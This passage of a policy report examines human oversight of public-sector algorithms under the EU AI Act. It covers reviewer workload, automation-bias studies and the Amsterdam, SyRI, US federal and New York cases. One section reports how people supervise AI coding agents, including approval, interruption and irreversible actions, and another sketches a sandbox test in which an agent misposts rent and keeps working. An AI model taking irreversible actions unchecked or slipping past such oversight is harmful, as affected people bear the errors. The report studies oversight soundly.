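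The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In a country with such a law, a stadium that could lawfully use the technology would need two people to confirm a match before turning away a visitor. The police might need only one before stopping a suspect, even though a false match would usually do the suspect far more harm.

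### What the deployer has to provide

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk within the meaning of the Act, they must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend its use. Somebody therefore needs the power to suspend it, and the assessment should name that person.

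Article 26 also requires deployers to tell affected people about the system, which makes review on appeal more useful. They must also keep the system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. An office that deletes its logs after six months could have none to show a tribunal that hears an appeal in the ninth month. It should keep them at least until the time for appeals has passed.

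Article 26 sets no maximum caseload and no minimum time for a review. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. One can argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the article gives no figure to cite against an office that disagrees. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on the place of overseers in an organisation's governance. The wording of Article 26 supports her at least on time and staffing.

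### Six things to record

In question B.6.6 of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe asks whether developers have built in features for oversight where a system takes or substantially informs decisions that may affect human rights. It lists the ability to review or override outputs before and after they take effect, limits that keep the system within its intended scope, records that make outputs traceable, and named overseers with competence, training and authority. Because the question concerns design, the benefits office should put it to the supplier before signing a contract. In question C.4.1, the Council asks whether operators have enough training to understand the system's limitations and to intervene when a case is complex or uncertain or when something fails.

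Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS adds that operators need the means to intervene, relevant information, the real ability to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they want to reduce the risks to the people affected. Employers influence those intentions. During Robodebt, according to the EDPS, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because internal targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. Assessors can ask to see such targets, which are easier to check than an employee's motives.

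Together these sources suggest six things that an assessment should record:

| What to record | Question for the benefits office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the caseworker see the reasons for a flag and the original documents? | A walk-through with a real file |
| Competence | Does she know the benefit rules and the software's typical errors? | Training records; results on files with known errors |
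| Time | How many minutes does she have for each claim? | Caseload and working hours; timed reviews |
| Authority to disagree | Can she release a payment without asking a manager? | Job description; her permissions in the software |
| Freedom from penalty | What happens if she overrides often, or overrides a flag that was right? | Performance targets; confidential interviews |
| Record of overrides | Does the office log each override with a reason, and does anyone study the log? | The log; changes the office made because of it |

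Assessing authority requires evidence of both formal powers and actual practice, because documents can mislead. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisors had the formal power to override the algorithm, so an assessor who read only their job descriptions would have concluded that they were in control. In practice, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

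The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a formal mechanism that lets operators halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. This matters at the benefits office because caseworkers are likely to notice a pattern of wrong flags before anyone else. If a caseworker has already released 30 wrongly flagged claims from tenants with irregular incomes, stopping the flags would help the next such tenant sooner than releasing another claim after it is flagged.

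A record of overrides is hard to interpret on its own. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. An assessor needs an independent check to tell whether such a figure reflects good recommendations or a lack of scrutiny. If the benefits office's caseworkers overturn 5% of flags, for example, and a careful recheck of a representative sample finds that 20% of all flags were wrong, the caseworkers are missing at least three-quarters of the errors.

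Managers can also misuse the record. The checklist suggests using override frequency to measure how well oversight works, which is reasonable for the office as a whole. But if a manager set override targets for individual caseworkers, they would have a reason to override claims without reading them. The Council of Europe separately asks about risks to operators, such as excessive surveillance and undue stress. The office can reduce both problems by analysing overrides by type of claim and leaving them out of individual appraisals.

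### Three minutes a case

Time is the easiest of the six to calculate. Suppose a national benefits agency uses similar software, which flags 3,000 claims a week, and has five reviewers with 30 hours each to check them. That gives 150 hours a week, or three minutes per claim. If one reviewer is ill, each claim gets two minutes and 24 seconds.

How long a proper review takes depends on the task. The EDPS notes that confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver has committed an offence. The agency can find its own figure by timing experienced caseworkers on a varied set of files, some of them with known errors. Suppose the average is 15 minutes, which gives the reviewer time to read the claim, compare it with bank statements, consider the claimant's explanation and write down reasons. The number of reviewers the agency needs is:

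claims per week × minutes per review ÷ (60 × hours per reviewer)

With these figures, the agency would need 3,000 × 15 ÷ (60 × 30) = 25 reviewers, five times as many as it has. The result depends on the assumed review time, but even six-minute reviews would require ten people.

If the five reviewers insist on taking 15 minutes, they finish 600 claims a week and the backlog grows by 2,400. After four weeks, 9,600 claims are waiting, which is 16 weeks' work. If flagged claimants receive nothing in the meantime, careful review will itself cost some of them their homes. The agency can avoid both the backlog and the three-minute review in several ways:

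| Choice | Weekly work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | 25 people carry out 3,000 full reviews | 20 more salaries |
| Fewer flags | Five people carry out 600 full reviews | The agency pays some ineligible claims that the software would have flagged |
| Narrower delegation | Five people carry out 3,000 one-minute checks and up to 400 full reviews | Payments continue during the review, so the agency has to recover some money later |

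Hiring is the simplest choice, but it may use up the savings that justified the software. It costs even more if the agency follows the EDPS checklist, under which more than one person independently oversees decisions with legal effects or a high impact, such as withdrawing funds. Two full reviews of every flagged claim would take 50 people.

The agency can reduce the number of flags in a few minutes by raising the threshold. It should then check which tenants are still flagged. If the software overestimates the risk of tenants with irregular incomes, they could make up a larger share of the remaining 600 than of the original 3,000.

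Under the narrower delegation, a flag no longer stops a payment; only a full review that finds the claimant ineligible does. A reviewer first spends one minute comparing each flagged claim with tax records, and only claims that don't match get a full review. The quick checks take 50 hours a week, which leaves 100 hours for 400 full reviews. One minute is very little, but a mistake at this stage does limited harm, because the family is still paid if the claim skips full review, and while the review is under way if it doesn't. The plan fails if many more than 400 claims a week don't match, so the agency should test it on past claims first.

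Whichever option it chooses, the agency can use the calculation to set a limit in its FRIA on how many claims each reviewer handles per shift. The checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift and a rule that operators do no other tasks while overseeing the system. At 15 minutes a claim, a six-hour shift allows 24 full reviews. An authority can use the logs to check whether reviewers stayed within that limit, but could not use them to check a promise that "a competent officer reviews all flagged claims".

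An agency should not use more review time to make up for software that is wrong too often. The EDPS advises organisations not to put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm. If full reviews overturn a third of the flags, the agency should withdraw the software until the provider has fixed it, even if the agency could afford all 25 reviewers.

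## Whether human overseers catch errors and discrimination

The benefits agency has 25 reviewers and allows 15 minutes for each claim, which is enough time to find wrong flags. Reviewers may still miss them, and results have varied widely in studies of human overseers. Polish job centre clerks almost never changed the computer's result, while child-welfare screeners in the United States corrected many faulty scores. Recruiters and bankers in a European experiment largely ignored the software's advice, yet its bias still affected whom they chose.

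### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend money to, with or without advice from software.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants, so that they could check hiring and lending choices against correct answers. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return to the lender. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

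The researchers then trained two kinds of software on the applicants' results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality and graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The "fair" kind used only age, education, income and an interview score. About a third of the professionals worked with each kind, and the rest worked alone. Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers warned users of the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

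The advice had little influence on any single choice. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair software no more often than the generic one. But over 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, advice that raised the share of men picked from 50% to 55% would give men 50 more jobs.

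Working alone, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair software, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic software, they discriminated more against Italians, but the result for gender is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the generic software turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The detailed results in the longer report show a weaker preference for women overall and a reversal among male participants. In both accounts, the professionals did not filter out the software's bias.

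Participants had stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and they acted on these biases about as much with the software as without it.

Their departures from the advice did not improve the results:

| | Without software | Generic software | Fair software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: average repayment on a loan of 100 | 109 | 110 | 107 |
| The same if they had always taken the advice | – | 120 | 115 |
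| Recruiters: average sums done by the person hired | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| The same if they had always taken the advice | – | 65 | 61 |

The table probably overstates the software's advantage, because the researchers trained it on the same applicants whom the professionals judged and did not test it on a separate group. The professionals knew only six facts about each applicant, none of them an arithmetic test score, and without software they did no better than chance. A recruiter with a CV, references and an hour-long interview might recognise more bad advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence on discrimination than on whether experts can catch a system's mistakes.

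A staff survey would not have revealed any of this. Professionals who reported relying on the software were no more likely to follow it than the others. Users of the generic software rated its fairness as highly as the other users rated that of the fair software, even though the researchers had told them how it worked. In interviews, 13 participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

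EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an article from the JRC unit behind the study, describes overseers as largely ignoring the AI systems' advice. This is closer to the study's numbers than the unit's later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which describes overseers as equally likely to follow fair and unfair systems. That description is easy to misread as meaning that overseers usually did what the systems advised.

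### Polish clerks who rarely changed the result

Poland's job-centre profiling system, described in the previous section, provides better evidence of deference. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, clerks changed the category it assigned in just under 1 in 100 cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a figure below 4%.

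Clerks had to justify rejecting the computer's category but not accepting it, which made it easier to agree. They also had heavy workloads and faced pressure from managers. Faith in the computer does not explain the figures, since 44% of local job centres said in a government evaluation that the profiling was useless in their daily work. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) likewise found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it.

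The low override rate leaves out some corrections, however. The software used 24 answers about each person, and clerks entered 16 of them during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. Some clerks picked answers that would produce the category they wanted, and the system then recorded that the clerk and the computer agreed. An assessor who looked only at the override rate would miss both these corrections and the fact that the data about those job seekers had become unreliable.

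Clerks could not correct the system's biggest flaw because they handled one file at a time and could not see the quotas behind the scoring or how results differed between groups. The labour ministry had set the scoring to place 60% of unemployed people in the middle category and 20% in each of the other two, and later changed this to 70% and 15%. It had done no statistical analysis of whether the categories matched people's needs. The ministry estimated that the later change would affect the category of more than a tenth of unemployed people. Poland's audit office found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third category, for which job centres had little to offer.

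The Polish software followed fixed rules and was not AI, so the case provides little evidence about how people respond to a sophisticated prediction. It does provide strong evidence that giving staff the right to override software achieves little if using that right takes time and exposes them to blame.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A technical fault in a risk-scoring program used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study how people respond to wrong scores in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 calls to the county's child-welfare hotline. Screeners decide whether a social worker should investigate the family named in each call. From August 2016, the program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the score for the risk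 that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more.

The county later discovered that the program had been using some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of facts from the family's records. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

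| Calls | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, but too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Displayed as requiring investigation | 66% |
| Displayed as requiring investigation by mistake | 57% |

The screeners took some account of the program's scores. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the calls in the highest-risk group, up from 58%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But they also noticed many cases in which the score was too low. When social workers followed up those calls in the 11–15 range, they opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families, compared with 15% for other calls in that range. This suggests that the screeners were right to worry, although the social workers could also have misjudged cases.

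Screeners were better at noticing danger the program had missed than at sparing wrongly flagged families an investigation. A call can justify an investigation whatever its score, so the 57% in the table is not an error rate. But screeners investigated wrongly flagged calls only nine percentage points less often than flagged calls in general. For an assessor concerned with respect for family life, this is much less reassuring than the result for underestimated risk.

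De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners corrected the program's errors. The screeners heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which were correct even when the program's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The study could not separate these factors, and that experience may become less common as new staff replace those who once worked without a score. Needing a supervisor's approval did not stop the screeners, so that kind of obstacle does not by itself explain the Polish result.

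### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow a system more readily when it confirms what they already think of someone. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence. They ran three experiments, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants. In the first, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Those told that it came from an algorithm did not defer to it more than those told that it came from a human expert.

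The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference, so the problem was prejudice rather than excessive trust in machines.

In the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group from before the scandal. If they are right, a benefits office can't assume that officials will stay as alert once the news coverage stops.

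Later work suggests that bias in the advice matters as well as bias in the person. The JRC's participants acted on their own preferences, but the generic software also shifted their choices. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, cites *No Thoughts Just AI*. According to that paper's subtitle, biased hiring recommendations from language models "alter human decision making and limit human autonomy". An office that tests only its software or only its staff can therefore miss discrimination that appears when the two work together.

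### People supervising AI agents

In all these studies, people judged one recommendation at a time, but a person supervising an agent also has to decide when to check its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people make that decision, based on data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from other agents that customers built with its models.

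By default, users of Claude Code approve each action. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops. The median turn is about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

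Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. Anthropic counted interruptions, not mistakes, so these figures don't show how many errors the users caught or missed. About a third of the interruptions supplied technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

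Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, such as editing a file. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. About 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The company's own model classified the calls, and some customers may review the work later without Anthropic seeing it.

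The agent can also prompt oversight by stopping to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only when the agent recognizes that it is uncertain, and an agent that has misread an instruction may not. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that agents working with less oversight have more room to misread what a user wants.

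These figures don't transfer easily to the housing office and its arrears agent. Almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where programmers can run the code and are usually affected themselves if it fails. A housing officer who misses a wrong eviction notice may not learn of the mistake until the tenant complains. The officer also has less reason to watch closely, because the tenant is the one harmed.

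### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and finds that they assume, without examining it, that people can provide that oversight. It argues that if people can't, these policies can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable and an agency may adopt software that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

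The requirement also lets both the vendor and the agency blame the agency's reviewer when the software harms someone. If the benefits agency gives a reviewer three minutes for each claim and a family loses its home, the reviewer's name is on the decision, even though managers chose the software and set the caseload. The Polish clerks had good reason to worry about this, because changing a category left a written justification with their name on it.

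Green proposes replacing this reliance on individual reviewers with two stages of institutional oversight. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public then reviews these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only with approval. Both stages go beyond Article 27, which requires a deployer to describe its oversight and notify an authority.

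Human oversight sometimes works, as it did in Allegheny County. Green asks each agency for evidence that its oversight works, not for an end to human involvement. The Allegheny evidence emerged only because of a fault after the program was already in use, and a county with less experienced screeners could not assume the same result.

Another reply is that ambiguous cases need human judgement. HIIG, a German internet research institute, argues this from a case study of lending. One such case might be an applicant whose income fell during an illness and has since recovered. Participants in the JRC interviews also believed they were better than AI at judging individual cases, yet the professionals in the experiment chose no better with the software than without it. The argument is a good reason to keep people involved where they have information the software lacks, but an office still has to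 check that they use it.

Better design can help too. Cognitive forcing functions "can reduce overreliance on AI", according to the title of a 2021 study, *To Trust or to Think*, cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024). These features make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Explanations are less promising. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

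Green's second stage may also be impractical, because an agency may use dozens of small tools and few citizens would take part in a public review of each one. Limiting public approval to systems that can take away someone's income, home or liberty would solve most of this problem. His first stage is harder to dispute, because an agency that counts a reviewer as a safeguard ought to know whether the reviewer catches errors or discrimination. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, similarly concludes that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

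### Which conditions made a difference

Few of these studies varied one condition at a time, so the evidence is stronger for some entries in this table than for others.

| Condition | Evidence | What the benefits office could do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the original records | Probably helped screeners correct faulty scores (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | Show the claim and bank statements next to the flag |
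| Experience of deciding without software | Probably helped, in the same study | Have new caseworkers learn on unflagged claims, and keep some for practice |
| A duty to justify only disagreement | Made agreement easier in Poland (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur) | Ask for a short reason either way |
| A warning that the software may discriminate | Did not stop its bias from influencing choices (Gaudeul and colleagues) | Remove the bias from the software; don't rely on a warning |
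| An explanation of the algorithm | Did not teach people to reject poor advice (The Parliament Magazine) | Test whether an explanation helps before paying for it |
| An independent judgement first | Reduced overreliance in a 2021 study | Hide the score until the caseworker has recorded a view |

The last measure would also give the office a record of each caseworker's judgment before they saw the score. If caseworkers often change their judgments to match the score, and later checks show that their first judgments were right, the office has direct evidence of automation bias.

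### Testing the reviewers before launch

An office can test its own human oversight by giving caseworkers files with known answers. Suppose the benefits office collects 300 old claims that its software flags. Careful investigation has shown that 60 are honest and 240 are ineligible. Caseworkers decide some of the files with the flag visible and others without it, and no one sees the same file twice. They work at their normal pace and targets, because a test without the usual pressure would overstate how well they perform.

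The results might look like this:

| Who decides | Honest claims refused, out of 60 | Ineligible claims paid, out of 240 | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Caseworkers alone | 6 | 60 | 66 |
| Caseworkers with the software | 18 | 24 | 42 |

The caseworkers correct 42 of the 60 wrong flags, or 70%, and caseworkers and software together make the fewest mistakes. Yet honest claimants are three times as likely to lose their benefit as they would be without the software. An office would miss this if it compared only total mistakes or tested the caseworkers only with the software. The test can't show whether the money saved justifies the extra refusals, which is a question of proportionality.

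The 70% is also uncertain, since with 60 wrong flags the true rate could be from about 57% to 80%. The range is wider if only a few caseworkers handled all the files. The office should decide beforehand what rate it needs and what it will do if the caseworkers fall short. Otherwise, a manager who has already paid for the software will be tempted to accept any result.

Discrimination needs a different test, because a single file rarely reveals it. The office can prepare pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality and give the two versions to different caseworkers. If the caseworkers refuse the foreign claimants more often, the office repeats the comparison without the software to see whether the software, the staff or both caused the difference. The office should compare final decisions because the JRC found that the preference for Germans persisted even when the software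 ignored nationality.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a provider and a deployer can have different ideas of fairness in hiring, which makes it hard to prove that automation bias distorted a reviewer's decision. The office can reduce the problem by having two experienced officials judge each test file separately. If the officials disagree about a file, the office should not count a caseworker's answer as an error. It should still keep the file, because the disagreement shows where staff need clearer guidance.

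A test before launch also contains far more errors than a normal working day, and people stay alert when they expect mistakes. If only 2% of flags were wrong in practice, a test at that rate would need 3,000 files to include 60 wrong flags, and reviewing the files at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours. An office can save time by running the small test first and then adding a few fictitious claims to the normal queue every week. No family loses money if a caseworker gets a fictitious claim wrong. Staff should know that the queue includes these claims, but not which ones they are.

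The test for the housing office's agent has to include timing. The agent runs in a copy of the system that can't send real letters, where it credits one tenant's rent to another's account and carries on working. The assessor records whether the officer notices, how long it takes, and how many letters would have gone out by then. An officer who finds the mistake after two days has overseen the agent successfully only if the letters were still waiting for approval.

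Until an office has such results, the assessor should calculate the residual risk as if the reviewers corrected nothing. The university in the Catalan case study instead counted tutors' judgement among the measures that lowered a rating, without testing whether tutors would disagree with a prediction. The university can lower the rating if a later test shows that they do.

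## Whether assessments change what gets deployed

An organisation can test its reviewers, rate the system's effect on every right and publish the results, then deploy the same system it had already chosen. The best way to measure how often this happens would be to compare similar projects with and without an assessment. Most of the evidence is weaker and comes from a few well-documented projects and counts of how many organisations published what a law required. Some successes may also be missing from this evidence, because a project that an assessment ends early can leave no public record.

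### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI, tried its system on real applicants and then abandoned it. Caseworkers in the city can send a suspicious welfare application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, and it expected to save €2.4 million a year.

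Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because these can indirectly reveal ethnic origin. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic contributed to a score. But they trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice that had influenced the investigators.

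The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the assessments, including a DPIA and the Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, a Dutch method known as IAMA. The entry also describes the human oversight, in which one enforcement officer would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and an employee of another department would decide. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

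The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After the council gave feedback, staff reduced the number of variables and removed age. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the software disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

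### What the tests and the pilot showed

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured how often its caseworkers wrongly flagged members of each group, so it could compare the model with the existing process. The table combines the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* with those in the joint investigation.

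| Who or what did the screening | Wrong flags by nationality | Wrong flags by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More for Dutch applicants | More for women |
| First model | About 30% more for non-Dutch applicants; nearly twice as many for non-Western as for Western nationalities | 14% more for men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Still more for men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | More for Dutch applicants | 22% more for women |

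Whether these figures show bias depends on how the city measures it. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, which looks like bias against the non-Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly, which looks like bias against the Dutch. The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, reducing the gap on one measure widens it on another. An assessment therefore has to record which measure the organisation chose and why.

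To correct the model, the developers changed the weight of each past case in training based on its outcome and the applicant's nationality. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but a gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The pilot took place in spring and summer 2023, though sources disagree on the exact months. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. One reason is that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, but it couldn't explain the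 reversed bias as simply.

The gap between men and women may have been partly due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, the gap would be about 22%, which could easily arise by chance. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the system was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

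Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The written assessments and expert consultations before the pilot had led to approval. The city ended the project because it had decided in advance to measure fairness and accuracy in live use, and because an official accountable to the city council was willing to act on the results.

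The city has since gone back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Stopping the software spared applicants its errors but did not correct those that caseworkers were already making. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. It estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

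### SyRI

The Dutch national government took much less care with SyRI, a system that linked records from different public bodies to find possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind it violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The law had taken effect in 2014, and ending its use took a lawsuit by civil society groups, joined by a trade union.

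Officials could use 17 categories of data, including tax, housing, debt, education and health insurance. A processing agency replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model that gave points for each warning sign. If a person scored above a fixed threshold, the agency restored the name and analysts decided whether to issue a risk report. The authorities could use the report for two years and had no duty to tell the person about it. They kept the model and the warning signs secret.

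The government had carried out a DPIA for the legislation before the GDPR applied, and argued that it did not need another for each project. The court did not accept this without further explanation, especially since the authorities had run only about five projects under the law. Each public body checked whether its own data were necessary, but no independent party checked beforehand whether combining all the data was justified. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members represented bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

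The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. They found that nobody could check whether SyRI discriminated, and they did not conclude that it had. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, so the system risked linking poverty or a migration background to fraud. The analysts' review was not a sufficient safeguard because their method was also secret.

An assessment that addressed the court's objections would have had to ask at least these questions about each project:

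- What evidence shows that each warning sign predicts fraud, and who outside the inspectorate has checked it?
- Does this project need all the linked records together, or would a few of them be enough?
- Why did the authorities choose this neighbourhood, and how will the project affect residents who have done nothing wrong?
- How will a person learn about a risk report and challenge it?
- Who outside the participating bodies can refuse permission?

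A DPIA for the whole law could hardly answer the second and third questions, because the answers differ between neighbourhoods. Honest answers might not have ended SyRI, since the court left room for a version with more transparency or other safeguards to offset the secrecy. But the government would have seen the main legal weakness before any residents' data went into the system.

### US agencies after the April 2026 deadline

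SyRI and Smart Check are only two projects, and journalists and courts tend to examine the controversial ones. Evidence from US federal agencies is broader. In Memorandum M-25-21, OMB, the White House budget office, required agencies to apply minimum safeguards, including impact assessments, to high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* draws on agencies' inventories and on questions the outlet sent to 28 agencies later that month.

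| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and reported full compliance |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use; an independent review was unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
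| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; another did not yet meet all the requirements |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no updated inventory |

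Five high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs and the State Department moved out of deployment or a pilot, so the deadline may have affected what agencies use. The inventories don't establish that it did, because agencies also retire software for other reasons. A completed inventory field is weak evidence of an assessment's quality. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

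Agencies can also avoid the safeguards by reclassifying a system. The Energy Department may have been right to reclassify its two uses, which included general Microsoft office assistants, but an outsider would need its reasons to judge. Waivers were rare, but that is weak evidence of compliance because an agency that reclassifies a system doesn't need one. The department did waive an independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

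Homeland Security matters most among the agencies without an update. Its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and try to identify them from biometric data. A wrong match could have far more serious consequences than a mistake by most of the tools in the published inventories.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits, which are narrower than rights-impact assessments, but researchers have measured compliance with it in unusual detail. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly independent audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

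The other 373 employers may not have broken the law by publishing no audit. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. It covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. So two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The public can't tell whether a missing audit was required, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

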